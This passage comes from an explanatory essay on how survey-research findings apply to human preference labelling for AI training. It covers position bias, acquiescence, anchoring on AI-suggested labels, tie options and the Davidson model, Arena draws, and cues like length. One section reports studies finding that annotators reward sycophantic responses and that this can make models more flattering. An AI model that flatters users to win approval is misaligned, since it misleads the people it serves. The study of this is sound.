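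Keeping only the votes for the second completion discards most of the data when the bias toward the first is strong. Of Copilot Arena's original 11,604 votes, only about 1,600 would remain. The preferred completion would also be second in every remaining pair, so an AI judge that always chose the second would get a perfect score unless someone shuffled the order again. And the people who chose the second completion may have been comparing different kinds of code from those who didn't.

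Without swapping, the errors can be much larger. The estimated score gap would be 0.99 if A were always on the left and 0.53 if it were always on the right. If the developer had always put the newer model on the left, the labels would exaggerate its improvement.

### Habit or tie-breaker

Some annotators may use position only when the choice is close. A constant added to the Bradley-Terry formula represents this:

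P(left chosen) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(c + rleft − rright)))

If c is 0.2, the left response wins 55% of the time when the two are equally good. Sports statisticians model home advantage the same way. The effect of c on A's win rate depends on how close the choice is, whereas a fixed habit has the same effect on every pair.

| Share who would prefer A if position had no influence | Advantage of being on the left, if 10% always take the left | Advantage of being on the left, if c = 0.2 |
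|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10 points | 10 points |
| 70% | 10 points | 8.4 points |
| 95% | 10 points | 1.9 points |

A developer can check whether annotators are reading the responses by looking at pairs with an obvious winner. If the response on the left still has a ten-point advantage in those pairs, some annotators aren't reading. If the advantage nearly disappears, they are probably reading, and position affects their choice only when they have little other reason to prefer one response.

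How much swapping the order helps also depends on whether position is a tie-breaker or a fixed habit. If position only breaks ties, averaging the two orders for the 70% pair gives 69.8%, so the preference is barely diluted. If most people choose by position out of habit, much more dilution remains. Under the simple account of Copilot Arena, in which 72% of votes automatically go to the top response, a model that wins 70% of the real comparisons would win only 56% overall, even with random placement.

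### When the remaining error isn't random

Surveys use the same remedy, usually called rotation. Holbrook and colleagues recommend it to every polling organization. Krosnick and Alwin had pointed out earlier that rotation leaves each person's answer as distorted as before and only makes the effect look like unreliability across the whole sample. Krosnick and Presser warned in a 2010 chapter on questionnaire design that the remaining error may not be random.

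Some people are more prone to order effects than others. In the survey about children, income correlated more strongly with valuing self-direction over conformity when the list was reversed (0.46 compared with 0.27). The difference was only marginally significant, and Krosnick and Alwin found it hard to explain. But it illustrates how order can change the apparent relationship between people's circumstances and their values, as well as the popularity of each option.

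The same could happen in labelling if annotators rely on position more for difficult material. Suppose that no annotators rely on position for short everyday answers, but 30% always choose the left response when comparing long technical ones. In both cases, 70% of those who judge the responses prefer the more accurate one. After swapping, the accurate response wins 70% of the everyday comparisons and 64% of the technical ones, and the score gap falls from 0.85 to 0.58. A reward model trained on these labels would give accuracy less weight in technical answers, although the annotators who judged them cared about it just as much.

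If tired or less experienced annotators choose by position more often, their preferences will count for less in the data. Randomizing the positions of the responses can't restore those preferences, because the labels never recorded them.

### What came earlier in the session

The order of the comparisons can matter, as well as the order of the responses within each one. Most research on this is about labelling single texts. Eckman and colleagues cite a 2017 study by Mathur and others that detected order effects in two standard language datasets. They also cite preliminary evidence from Beck and others (2022) of a contrast effect, in which a very hateful post makes the posts after it seem less hateful. Contrast, fatigue or practice may explain the decline in flagged tweets that Beck and others found in 2024.

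Contrast with earlier responses should affect scores more than choices. If an annotator has just read an excellent answer, she may score the next two responses ten points lower each, but the difference between them stays the same. Choices are more likely to change if an earlier comparison affects what she looks for. An annotator who has just caught an invented quotation may check the facts in the next few responses and pay less attention to their tone.

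Fatigue could affect either format. The Gallup results suggest that it would make annotators rely increasingly on position, but only after more than 20 questions. Annotators often label many more items than that. The more recent evidence on fatigue, from *Cascading Biases* and Keswani and colleagues, is mixed, and neither study measured reliance on position.

Eckman and colleagues recommend showing the items to each annotator in a different random order. Like randomizing sides, this doesn't remove the effect from any individual label, but it keeps the same items from always coming up when annotators are tired. Random ordering conflicts with active learning, in which an algorithm chooses the next item according to what the model would learn most from. Such an algorithm may give annotators a long run of similar or difficult items, and Eckman and colleagues knew of no research that considered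 both how much the model learns from each item and how item order affects annotators.

A developer who already randomizes which response appears on the left can look for fatigue in existing labels by comparing how often the left response wins early and late in a session. If it wins 52% of the time in the first hour and 58% in the fourth, annotators are relying more on position later in the session. A steady rate wouldn't rule out fatigue, because tired annotators might use a different shortcut, such as choosing the longer response.

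## Do annotators agree with whatever is put to them?

People who don't want to weigh the options can choose one by its position or, if the question contains a statement, agree with it. Acquiescence is survey researchers' term for agreeing or saying yes regardless of content. People who acquiesce all push the result in the same direction, toward agreement.

### Agreeing with a statement and with its opposite

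Researchers measure acquiescence by asking people about a statement and its opposite. In their 2010 chapter on questionnaire design, Krosnick and Presser averaged the results of many such studies. On average, 52% of people agreed with a statement, but only 42% disagreed with its opposite, although both answers express the same view. When the same people were asked about both statements, 22% agreed with both and 10% disagreed with both. In other studies, the share who agreed with a view presented on its own was 14 percentage points higher than the share who chose it over the alternative.

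Not everyone who agrees with both versions is acquiescing. Careless readers may agree with both or reject both, and a person can reasonably reject both "taxes are too high" and "taxes are too low". But carelessness alone should produce about as many double rejections as double agreements, so the 12-point difference is a better guide to acquiescence than the 22%. The first pair of figures suggests a similar rate. If 10% of people agree with anything, they add 10 points to the 52% and nothing to the 42%. Of the remaining 90%, 47% (42 out of 90) hold the view.

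In 2023 the political scientists Seth Hill and Molly Roberts reported that acquiescence inflates estimates of how many people believe conspiracy theories. They showed people either a claim or its negation, such as that Pope Francis had or had not endorsed Donald Trump. Cruz, Bouyamourn and Ornstein (2026) reanalysed and repeated the study in *Survey Quality and Acquiescence Bias*. They counted "not sure" as half an endorsement. In the original data, endorsement of a claim was 14.7 points higher when people endorsed it by answering "true" than when they did so by answering "false" to its negation. The gap was 11.7 points in a repeat on the same online platform and 4.9 points in a higher-quality panel.

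On the cheaper platform, people who reported postgraduate degrees acquiesced the most. Decades of earlier research had found the opposite, and the pattern disappeared on the better panel. Cruz and colleagues blame inattentive people and people who lied about their education. A weak version of the pattern remained even among those who had passed every attention check, so a developer who recruits annotators from a low-quality pool can't count on such checks to remove the problem.

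### Why people say yes

The people in both of these panels leaned towards "true" even though they answered online, with no interviewer to please. This counts against one explanation, that people agree out of politeness because it makes conversation go more smoothly.

Personality may also play a part. The psychologist Douglas Jackson gave the same people a scale of authoritarian attitudes and a version with the statements reversed. People who agreed with one version tended to agree with the other, so the two sets of scores were positively correlated, when consistent answers would have produced a negative correlation. This shows that some people acquiesce more than others, but not that an agreeable character is the cause.

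Sociologists have suggested that respondents agree out of deference to a researcher they see as having higher status. Krosnick's 1999 review cites evidence that people of lower social status acquiesce more, but also several studies that failed to find this. Cruz and colleagues tested a variant in which educated people defer to the researcher on political events they only half remember. They found little support for it, and acquiescence was unrelated to political knowledge.

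Krosnick favours satisficing as the explanation for acquiescence. On his account, people first look for reasons why a statement might be true, and those saving effort stop before they look for reasons against it. His review reports more acquiescence when questions are difficult, when people are tired and when researchers encourage guessing. Explanations based on politeness or personality would not predict these patterns. Acquiescence is also more common among people with less education, but deference could explain that too, because education and status are correlated. Effort is the easiest explanation for the difference between the two online panels.

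### A choice with nothing to agree with

Annotators giving a standard preference label compare two responses, so they have no statement to agree with. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, for example, the options ranged from "A much better" to "B much better". The instructions also avoided presenting more personalized answers as desirable, so annotators had no hint about which answer to favor.

Survey researchers recommend a format much like the comparisons used in AI training as a remedy for acquiescence. Cruz and colleagues advise against agree/disagree questions. They prefer the approach of the 2020 American National Election Studies, an academic survey of voters, which showed people a claim and its opposite and asked which was more likely to be true. AI developers adopted comparisons for other reasons, but they also avoided this well-known survey error.

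A side-by-side comparison gives annotators no statement to agree with, but someone who would have said yes to save effort may choose the response on the left instead. Careless wording can also reintroduce the tendency to agree. If the question is "Is response B better than response A?" and 10% of annotators always say yes, B will win 55% of the votes on a pair that divides everyone else equally.

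### Yes-or-no flags and agreement scales

Besides comparing responses, annotators often answer questions about individual ones. Those who worked on InstructGPT, for example, answered yes-or-no questions such as whether a response failed to follow the instruction. Developers use similar questions to flag harmful content and policy violations, and some ask annotators how much they agree with a statement such as "this response is helpful".

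On an agreement scale, acquiescence may do little damage if it raises every response's score by the same amount, because the ranking stays the same. It distorts yes-or-no flags more, especially when few responses should be flagged. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 responses are harmful, and that 10% of the labels come from people who always say yes while all the other labels are correct. If the question is "Is this response harmful?", annotators flag all 50 harmful responses and 95 harmless ones. If it is "Is this response safe?", they miss five of the harmful responses but flag no harmless ones. A model trained on the first set of labels would probably be too cautious.

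Saving effort can also push people towards "no". Eckman and colleagues describe "motivated misreporting", in which survey respondents learn that a "yes" brings follow-up questions and start answering "no". In *Counterspeech for Mitigating the Influence of Media Bias* (2025), annotators first decide whether a comment contains offensive language, and only a "yes" sends it to a second stage with further questions. If the same people do both stages, every "yes" makes more work for them. A developer can't assume that hurried annotators will flag too much.

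### Hate speech on one screen or two

Eckman and colleagues support their case with the best-known experiment on yes-or-no labels, reported in *Annotation Sensitivity* (Kern, Eckman and colleagues, 2023). The researchers recruited 917 Americans on Prolific to label 3,000 tweets and randomly assigned each person to one of five versions of the task. One version showed "hate speech", "offensive language" and "neither" on a single screen, and people could tick both of the first two. The other versions asked about each label separately. Three people labelled each tweet in each version, and the researchers trained copies of BERT, a small language model, on the labels.

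| Version | Labelled hate speech | Labelled offensive | Model accuracy, hate speech | Model accuracy, offensive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both labels on one screen | 26.8% | 51.6% | 69.0% | 77.2% |
| Two screens per tweet, hate speech first | 29.6% | 58.8% | 70.4% | 79.2% |
| Two screens per tweet, offensive first | 28.2% | 58.5% | 68.1% | 80.2% |
| Hate speech for all tweets, then offensive | 33.5% | 54.4% | 70.1% | 79.7% |
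| Offensive for all tweets, then hate speech | 31.8% | 59.0% | 69.6% | 79.4% |

Accuracy here is the average of the model's success rates on tweets with and without the label, so guessing would score 50%.

Separate questions raised the rate of both labels, but the resulting models were clearly better only for offensive language. For hate speech, the one-screen model came fourth of five on this measure and first on another, which tests how well a model ranks hateful tweets above the rest. Kern and colleagues conclude that no version was clearly superior.

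The higher rates may arise because separate yes-or-no questions make people consider each option, whereas people given a list may tick one or two and stop. Eckman and colleagues give this explanation but add that the yes-or-no format can also encourage acquiescence. If it did so here, some of the additional labels are errors.

The results don't fit simple yes-saying very well. When both questions were on one screen, people did not label 48.4% of tweets as offensive and 73.2% as hate speech. Splitting the questions across two screens, with hate speech first, raised the offensive rate by 7.2 points. If that happened because about 15% of people had started saying yes to everything, the hate speech rate would have risen by about 11 points, but it rose by only 2.8.

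The last two rows of the table also count against yes-saying. Each label was less common when people applied it on their second pass through the tweets than when they applied it on their first. If tired people acquiesce more, it should have been more common. Kern and colleagues suspect that fatigue lowered the quality of the second pass, but haven't tested this.

Annotators may have left out labels that applied in the one-screen version. "Hate speech" was the first button, so people who ticked it and moved on would have missed "offensive language", the label that gained more from two screens. Seeing both options together may also have led people to exaggerate the difference between them and choose only one. Kern and colleagues suggest both explanations but can't separate them.

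Closer attention to each label therefore better explains the offensive language results, and the improvement in the models supports this explanation. The hate speech results are less clear. Some annotators may also have said yes only when they were unsure, which the calculation above can't rule out. Asking half the annotators whether a tweet is free of hate speech would settle the question, because acquiescence would then lower the rate of hate speech labels instead of raising it.

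The form also influences the labels when language models replace the annotators. Reiter, Kern and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable but Design-Sensitive*, had seven models label the same tweets under 12 task designs. The share of tweets labelled hateful or offensive had a standard deviation of 5.6 to 5.7 points across designs, compared with 2.7 to 3.3 points for people across the five versions above. The comparison is rough because the designs differed. The models sometimes labelled tweets in batches of six or reported their confidence.

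### Confirming a label that is already there

To save time, developers sometimes show annotators a suggested label and ask whether it is right. Surveys have a close equivalent. Eckman and colleagues report that respondents reminded of their answer from an earlier interview tend to say it still applies, even when they should update it.

Besides inviting acquiescence, such a suggestion can act as an anchor, a starting point that pulls a judgment towards it even when nobody asks for agreement. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) describes the classic demonstration, in which people estimated what percentage of United Nations members were African countries. They guessed 25% after a wheel of fortune landed on 10, and 45% after it landed on 65.

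In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) measured how much AI suggestions change labels. They asked crowd workers to identify themes in quotations from community discussions about health and vaccines in New York, with five people labelling each quotation. Without suggestions, 40% of the labels that GPT-4 had chosen were also chosen by a majority of annotators. When annotators could see GPT-4's choices, this rose to between 81% and 87%, depending on how the screen displayed them. Annotators took an average of 54 seconds per quotation without suggestions and 66 to 79 seconds with them, though those shown suggestions also had to rate how helpful they were.

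Annotators can be right to follow a suggestion. The task had 20 detailed labels, and a suggestion may remind someone of one they had overlooked. In *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a project on inferring facts about speakers from what they say, a language model correctly picked out examples that people had missed, such as an Italian speaker complaining that something didn't look vegetarian. The annotators saw the model's answers only after giving their own, so a developer could still tell what they had thought unaided.

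But Schroeder and colleagues also found that the suggestions changed what the data seemed to show. A majority of annotators applied the theme "basing decisions on data" to four quotations without suggestions and to 19 with them. GPT-4's average score for matching human labels, where 1 is perfect, rose from 0.47 to 0.79 when the humans had seen its answers. Agreement between annotators doesn't show that the labels are right either, because people who follow the same suggestion will agree even if it is wrong.

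In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) tested whether people accept wrong suggestions by planting some. They showed 2,784 people tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports. Each screen gave a figure "according to the AI" and asked, "Is this correct?" The researchers had written the suggestions themselves and knew the right answers.

People caught 82% of errors such as swapped digits and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of errors that couldn't be recognized without understanding the rules for what to count. A general habit of saying yes doesn't explain this, because in another table only 21% of people accepted a correct suggestion that required specialist knowledge to confirm. They seem to have judged by whether the figure looked right, which could lead them to accept an error or reject a correct answer.

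People rejected fewer suggestions when they had to make the extra effort of typing the correct value for each one they rejected. They let more errors through but also rejected fewer correct suggestions, so their overall accuracy was no worse. A bonus for the most accurate 10% made no clear difference, perhaps because people were already trying hard or because the 75-pence bonus was too small or too hard to win.

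Attitudes to AI predicted performance better than demographics did. People who viewed AI more favourably accepted more errors. Sceptics were more accurate overall, although they also rejected more correct suggestions. This resembles the deference explanation, with the AI in the researcher's place, but it is only a correlation, and fewer than half of the participants completed the attitude survey. Beck and colleagues also had no group that worked without suggestions, so they can't say how many of the errors people would have made anyway.

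These studies concern themes and numbers, and we have little direct evidence on whether annotators accept suggested preference labels. The closest comes from Wu, whose annotators seldom objected when their choices were swapped. The result suggests that asking annotators to check a recorded preference would catch few mistakes, although Wu's annotators weren't confirming an AI's suggestion.

This question matters in practice because some preference datasets already combine human and AI judgments. The guidelines for human annotators in *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which presents a family of reward models, covered the use of language models and web search. An annotator who asks a chatbot which response is better before deciding may, in effect, be confirming the chatbot's label.

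### Saying yes and liking agreement

Annotators may also prefer sycophantic responses, which tell users what they want to hear. This preference is easy to confuse with acquiescence, but an acquiescent annotator is reacting to the developer's question, whereas one who rewards a flattering reply is responding to its content and may sincerely like it.

Reversing the question separates acquiescence from a preference for flattery. If half the annotators are asked "Is A better?" and the other half "Is B better?", acquiescence helps whichever response the question names, while a preference for flattery helps the flattering response in both versions. A side-by-side choice removes acquiescence but not the preference for flattery.

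There is fairly strong evidence that people prefer responses that agree with them. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) found that matching the user's views was among the best predictors of which response people preferred in HH-RLHF. In the experiments in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), people rated sycophantic answers as higher in quality and were more willing to use the model again.

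Both tendencies can make a model more flattering. Annotators who like being agreed with choose the flattering response. Acquiescent annotators have the same effect if they confirm labels from an AI judge that already favours flattery, or say yes when asked whether a flattering reply is acceptable. Rewording the question or hiding the suggested label would help with acquiescence, but not with annotators who like being agreed with, because their labels accurately record what they prefer.

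## Should annotators be allowed to say they have no preference?

An annotator who always clicks on the left-hand response may do so because the form has no button for "no preference". Adding one might help, but survey researchers have argued for more than forty years about whether to offer the equivalent in surveys, an explicit "don't know" or "no opinion" option.

### The dispute among survey researchers

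Many people choose a no-opinion option if the question includes one. Smith reports that in Schuman and Presser's experiments, offering "don't know" typically raised the share who chose it by 20 to 25 percentage points. In a similar 1978 experiment, the General Social Survey asked people to place themselves on a scale from liberal to conservative. Only 4.7% said "don't know" when it wasn't offered, compared with 22.4% when it was. Other researchers found smaller effects: 11% of people chose the option in a study by Kalton, Collins and Brook (1978), and 9% did in one by McClendon (1986).

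Some of the answers that disappear are certainly non-attitudes. When interviewers asked people whether they had an opinion before asking what it was, the share who took a side on invented or very obscure laws fell from about a third to about a tenth.

But the option may also remove real opinions. Krosnick and colleagues argued in 2002 that it mostly encourages satisficing. If it filtered out people who would otherwise guess, the remaining answers should be better, but they found no such gain in surveys from around 1990. One of their tests used questions about paying for a public programme, with different prices for different people. Someone who answers at random ignores the price, so if the option filtered out guessers, the price should have mattered less when everyone had to answer, but it mattered just as much. The test can't rule out a modest amount of guessing, though, because if a tenth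 of the answers were random, the effect of price would shrink by only a tenth, which a survey could easily miss.

Gilljam and Granberg (1993) studied people who answered "don't know" to a question about nuclear power. Many of them gave an opinion when later questions made "don't know" harder to choose, and these opinions predicted their votes. Random answers couldn't have done that, but opinions formed during the interview from a general outlook or party loyalty might have.

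Many survey organizations took Krosnick's advice and stopped offering the option. Elkjær and Wlezien (2024), in *Estimating public opinion from surveys*, tested whether this still made sense for online surveys. They asked 4,810 Americans on Prolific whether they supported eight policies, and gave a random half of them a "don't know" button. Everyone could skip questions. People without the button skipped 10 of 19,240 questions (0.05%). People with it gave no opinion 15% of the time overall, and 38.5% of the time on the estate tax. So a developer who lets annotators skip a pair but doesn't give them a "no preference" button shouldn't conclude that everyone who answered had a preference.

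If everyone who wanted the button had chosen an answer at random without it, removing it should have moved opinion roughly two or three points towards an even split. The average shift was one point and not statistically significant, which is closer to what Krosnick would expect. However, among the 18% of people who knew least about politics, opinion split about evenly on whether to keep the estate tax when they had to choose, but when they could say "don't know", only 39% of those with an opinion wanted to keep it. This group's answers shifted in the same way on four other issues, but the shifts were smaller and not all of them were significant. The best-informed people's answers hardly changed on these five issues. On the remaining three issues, the least informed didn't shift in this way.

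A no-opinion option seems to remove guesses mainly when people know little about an obscure subject. Better-informed people also choose it, but their opinions divide in much the same way whether or not it is offered, so leaving it out does little harm.

### Torn between two answers

Some people say "don't know" because they are ambivalent. They gave more than a third of the answers that took no side in the election surveys that Converse used, and some of the other studies that Smith reviews found higher shares:

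| People surveyed | Share of non-committal answers that were ambivalent |
|---|---|
| American adults, on wind energy | 45% |
| Members of nine trade unions | about 50% |
| Taiwanese women aged 20 to 40, on abortion | 76% |
| American college students | 80% |

The studies measured ambivalence differently. In the wind energy survey, interviewers judged whether each person was undecided or had no opinion. In the Taiwanese study, researchers compared each "don't know" with the woman's other answers on a six-item scale. If she approved of abortion in some circumstances, rejected it in others and was unsure about a case in between, her uncertainty would help show where she stood.

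Smith lists other reasons for saying "don't know", including privacy, shyness, politeness and a wish to finish sooner. Some people also say it to hide an unpopular view. Elkjær and Wlezien cite Adam Berinsky (2004), who found this on questions about racial integration.

Because "don't know" can mean so many things, Krosnick and Presser preferred to leave it out and ask people how strongly they hold their opinions. Effortmark's *Book review* (2011), which draws practical advice from Schuman and Presser's experiments, also recommends asking about strength, but still advises researchers who want informed opinions to offer "don't know".

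Elkjær and Wlezien's results suggest that asking annotators how strong their preference is can't fully replace letting them say they have none. Even on the estate tax, 79% of the people who gave an answer said they were fairly or extremely sure of it. But 38.5% of people chose "don't know" when they could, so some of those who weren't offered that option probably claimed to be sure of an opinion when they would otherwise have chosen "don't know".

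### What labelling forms offer

Some labelling forms don't allow ties. *CARE* (2026) includes a scale from 0 (A is far superior) to 6 (B is far superior) that omits 3. If the responses are very close, the judge has to pick 2 or 4, for "slightly better". These instructions are for AI judges, but Anthropic had people use a similar scale, also without a midpoint, for early versions of Claude.

Other forms have a midpoint as well as grades of strength. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* used five options. In its 821 usable judgments, people rated one response much better 35% of the time, slightly better 47% of the time and about the same as the other 18% of the time. The researchers tested their models only on the "much better" judgments because the slight preferences were less consistent. They could not have separated the two if they had used a forced choice without grades.

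Annotators for *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization* (2026) could choose A, B, "Tie" or "Both bad / cannot judge". The last option combines confident judgments that both responses are wrong with cases where the annotator couldn't judge. The developer therefore can't distinguish prompts on which the model fails from prompts that someone else should look at.

Early evidence suggested that annotators would rarely decline to give an answer. When Beck and others (2022) offered a "don't know" option for labelling social media posts, under 3% used it. Ties were far more common in a small check for *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026), where annotators compared the final answers of two versions of an AI assistant and marked 39 of 96 pairs (41%) as equally good. Part of the difference may be that choosing "don't know"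 means admitting one's own uncertainty, which a tie doesn't require because it describes the responses. Annotators who worry about looking incompetent can report a tie without embarrassment, whatever their real reason.

### Four reasons for a tie

| Reason | Example | What closer study would do |
|---|---|---|
| Equal quality | Both replies name the right capital city in one sentence | The tie would remain |
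| Ambivalence | One reply is precise but cold, the other warm but vague | The annotator might stay torn, or choose by whichever quality came to mind |
| No basis for judging | The replies are long proofs that the annotator can't follow | An expert might see at once that one is wrong |
| No effort | The annotator skimmed both replies | Reading them would often produce a preference |

A developer can test whether an annotator finds two replies equally good or is torn between them by making a small improvement to one, such as correcting a typing error. An annotator who had found the replies equal should now prefer the corrected one, but an annotator torn between precision and warmth will probably still be torn, because the typing error has little to do with that conflict. Philosophers use this small-improvement argument to show that two options can be unequal in value without either being better.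 If they are right, the torn annotator violates the completeness axiom.

The ties in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* probably don't come from near-identical responses, because the researchers chose pairs that differed substantially. Ties were about equally common when the AI was instructed to be restrained in using what it knew about the person (16.1% of judgments) and when it was instructed to use as much personal detail as possible (16.2%). Some people may have found the two responses equally good or been unable to decide between them, and others may not have read closely. Having people judge the tied pairs again would help narrow this down, but all 75 pairs that people judged again were ones on which they had first expressed a preference.

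### A formula with room for ties

The Bradley-Terry model doesn't allow for ties, so developers have to discard them or convert them into something else. *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (2024) describes an earlier method for Chatbot Arena's rankings that counted each tie as half a win and half a loss. The statistician R. R. Davidson had published a more principled solution in 1970. As *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (2024) explains, he made the chance of a tie proportional to the geometric mean of the two responses' chances of winning:

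P(A chosen) = exp(rA) / D

P(B chosen) = exp(rB) / D

P(tie) = ν × exp((rA + rB)/2) / D

D = exp(rA) + exp(rB) + ν × exp((rA + rB)/2)

Here D makes the three probabilities add up to 1. The new number, ν, controls how common ties are, and *Davidson-Luce model for multi-item choice with ties* (2019) notes that different settings call for different values. With ν at zero, the formula turns back into Bradley-Terry. With ν at 0.5, it gives these results:

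| Score gap (rA − rB) | A chosen | Tie | B chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 20% | 40% |
| 1.5 | 69% | 16% | 15% |
| 3 | 86% | 10% | 4% |

At a gap of 1.5, A gets 82% of the votes that aren't ties, exactly as in the Bradley-Terry model. *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models* (2026) describes Davidson's formula as a "gated" model because it separates the chance that there is a winner from the chance that the winner is A.

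Suppose 60 annotators choose A, 20 choose B and 20 report a tie. If each tie counts as half a win, A has 70 votes to 30 and the estimated gap is 0.85. Fitted to this pair alone, Davidson's model estimates the gap from the 60 and 20 votes as 1.10 and uses the ties to set ν at 0.58. In practice, a developer would fit one ν to many pairs, so an unusually large number of ties on one pair would pull its estimated gap towards zero.

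That is right if the annotators found the two responses equally good, the only one of the four reasons that the formula represents properly. It can describe ambivalence only as equal scores, so it wrongly predicts that a small improvement to one response would lead annotators to favour it. Ties from people who can't judge or haven't read the responses don't fit at all, because those people may report ties however far apart the responses are in quality. In Davidson's model, the tie rate falls towards zero as the gap widens. If most annotators can't follow two proofs and call them a tie, the model will score a correct proof and a flawed one as nearly equal.

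Researchers could estimate a separate ν for each annotator to find out who reports ties most often, or for each type of prompt to find out where ties are most common, but neither set of estimates would explain why annotators report ties.

Researchers have had little human data for trying such models in training. In 2024, *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* listed the lack of human-labelled preference data with ties as a limitation, because such data is slow and expensive to collect.

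### Draws in public votes

The largest collections of ties come from Arena, where people type a question, compare the answers of two anonymous AI models and vote. If ties mean equal quality, they should be more common between evenly matched models. Two analyses of Arena votes reach different conclusions about whether they are.

*Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) examined three datasets in which 30–40% of votes were draws. The largest had 106,000 votes on 55 models. Rating systems normally treat a draw as a sign that the two models are equally good and move their ratings closer together. When the researchers skipped these adjustments, the ratings predicted later votes better, including the draws. The relative improvement was small, averaging between 0.5% and 3% depending on the rating system, but skipping the same number of votes at random didn't produce it.

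The difference between two models' ratings barely helped predict a draw. Draws were slightly less common only in the tenth of contests with the largest differences. The question mattered more. GPT-4.1 scored 3,000 of the questions for difficulty and subjectivity, each from 0 to 5. A draw was 1.37 times as likely when difficulty was 0, and 1.35 times as likely when subjectivity was 0. Most of the higher scores made no significant difference.

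In *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, Lee (2026) did find that ties were more common between closely matched models. The median tie rate was 11.4% across pairs of models but 21.1% among nearly even pairs. Arena has also let people vote that both answers are bad, and whether those votes were counted or excluded could explain part of the difference between Lee's tie rates and the 30–40% in the other datasets.

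Davidson's formula predicts that ties become rarer only slowly as the gap between models grows, which makes the two results look less contradictory. If 35% of votes between equal models were ties, a lead of 200 points on the Elo scale, commonly used for chess ratings, would reduce this only to about 32%, even though the stronger model would win three-quarters of the other votes. A nearly flat line is therefore weak evidence that ties are unrelated to equal quality. Lee's pairs were often more lopsided, with the stronger model typically winning 82% of the votes that weren't ties, so an effect was easier to see. The effect was also larger than the fall from 21% to about 17% that the formula predicts.

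Tang and colleagues' finding about easy questions is also consistent with the two answers being equally good. A strong model and a weak one can both name the capital of France, so a draw can describe the answers correctly but reveal little about the models. This is a good reason to be careful with draws in a leaderboard, which ranks models, but a preference label compares responses. The same pattern could also come from people who type "hello" to try out the site and don't care which greeting they get back. Ambivalence is a less likely explanation for most draws, because people should be torn more often over subjective questions, and the most subjective ones produced fewer draws.

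### Which side of the dispute fits annotators

The value of a tie option depends on how people would have chosen without it. Lee calculates that if one model wins 56% of non-tie votes, a developer needs about 731 of those votes for a 90% chance of detecting the difference. Suppose 21% of annotators would report a tie if they could.

| Form | How the 21% vote | Total votes needed |
|---|---|---|
| Tie allowed | They report a tie | about 930 |
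| Forced choice | They flip a coin | about 1,170 |
| Forced choice | They favour the better model as often as everyone else | about 730 |

Forcing a choice saves votes if the 21% lean towards the better model at least about half as strongly as everyone else, which here means choosing it about 53% of the time. That is only slightly more often than chance, and annotators who have read two everyday responses can probably manage it because, unlike someone hearing about a tax for the first time, they have the text in front of them and can look for a reason to prefer one.

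Slight preferences seem to contain some information. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, people repeated 59% of them after three days. If they had chosen at random, with the same overall share of ties as in the main study, they would have picked the same response again about 41% of the time. With only 29 cases, the difference could be due to chance. For ordinary responses, the result favours Krosnick's side. A scale that records the strength of each preference also lets a developer give the weak ones less weight.

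Having the text on the screen helps less when the annotator can't check what it claims. Someone who can't follow either of two proofs is much like the least informed people in Elkjær and Wlezien's survey, whose answers on the estate tax moved to an even split when they had to choose. The case for a no-opinion option is therefore stronger for specialised material. A "can't judge" option would be more useful than a tie because it doesn't imply that the responses are equally good.

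Payment by the task doesn't necessarily strengthen Krosnick's warning that people will use the no-preference option to avoid thinking, because every button on a labelling form takes one click. An annotator who doesn't intend to read can choose the left-hand response as quickly as a tie. Removing the tie button wouldn't make this person read, and would make their label look like a preference. It is more likely to increase the effort of annotators who read both responses but would otherwise stop before weighing them up.

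A developer could also discourage honest ties by scoring annotators on how often they match reference labels that are never ties. Every tie then counts as a mistake, while a guess matches about half the time, so an annotator who can't judge scores better by guessing.

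## What do annotators go by when they have no preference?

In Krosnick's theory, a strong satisficer skips recall and judgment and looks for an answer that will seem reasonable. The wording of "Which response is better?" contains no hint, so an annotator who answers this way has to find one in the responses. The ideal cue is quick to see and easy to defend if the developer asks about the label. Position on the screen is quick to see, but "it was more detailed" is a much better defence than "it was on the left".

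Length is the easiest cue for annotators with no preference to use, because they can see it without reading the responses. Headings, lists and bold type are almost as easy to see, and annotators can reasonably justify choosing them by saying "it was clearer". A confident tone takes a sentence or two to notice. Annotators can also go by whether a response agrees with the user, although many people sincerely like agreement. Fluency probably decides few choices now, because nearly all AI responses are fluent. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) reports that crowdworkers found grammar or spelling mistakes in only about 1% of the 900 texts they checked, which were mostly AI responses.

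### Three reasons to choose the fuller answer

Annotators who choose a response because of one of these features may still have had a preference. Suppose someone asks how to descale a kettle. Response A explains it in two sentences. Response B gives the same method in five numbered steps, with key words in bold and a closing remark on how often to do it. Of 100 annotators, 80 split evenly for reasons unrelated to length or layout. The other 20 all choose B, which wins 60 to 40.

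Those 20 might find numbered steps easier to follow while standing at the sink. If so, they value the numbering itself, and B is the better response for them.

Annotators might instead care about accuracy but not know how much vinegar a kettle needs, so they assume the longer answer is more likely to be right. This is sensible if longer answers are usually more accurate, though it can mislead them about a particular pair.

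Or they might have no view at all, and choose B because it looks as if more work went into it.

The Bradley-Terry formula gives B a lead of 0.41 in all three cases. Two changes to the task would separate them:

| Why the 20 chose B | Votes for B, original task | After an expert confirms that A and B are equally accurate | With a "no preference" button |
|---|---|---|---|
| They value numbered steps | 60 of 100 | 60 of 100 | 60 of 100 |
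| They take length as a sign of accuracy | 60 of 100 | 50 of 100 | 60 of 100 |
| They have no view | 60 of 100 | 60 of 100 | 40 of 80 |

The expert's note gives annotators who were treating length as a sign of quality a reason to stop, so they split evenly. The note gives annotators with no view nothing new to go on. The button separates annotators with no view from the others only if they use it, and an annotator who isn't reading can click B just as quickly as the button.

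Real annotators may have a mixture of these reasons, and none of the studies below made both changes. Most measure how much a feature affects choices but don't establish why.

### Padding and substance

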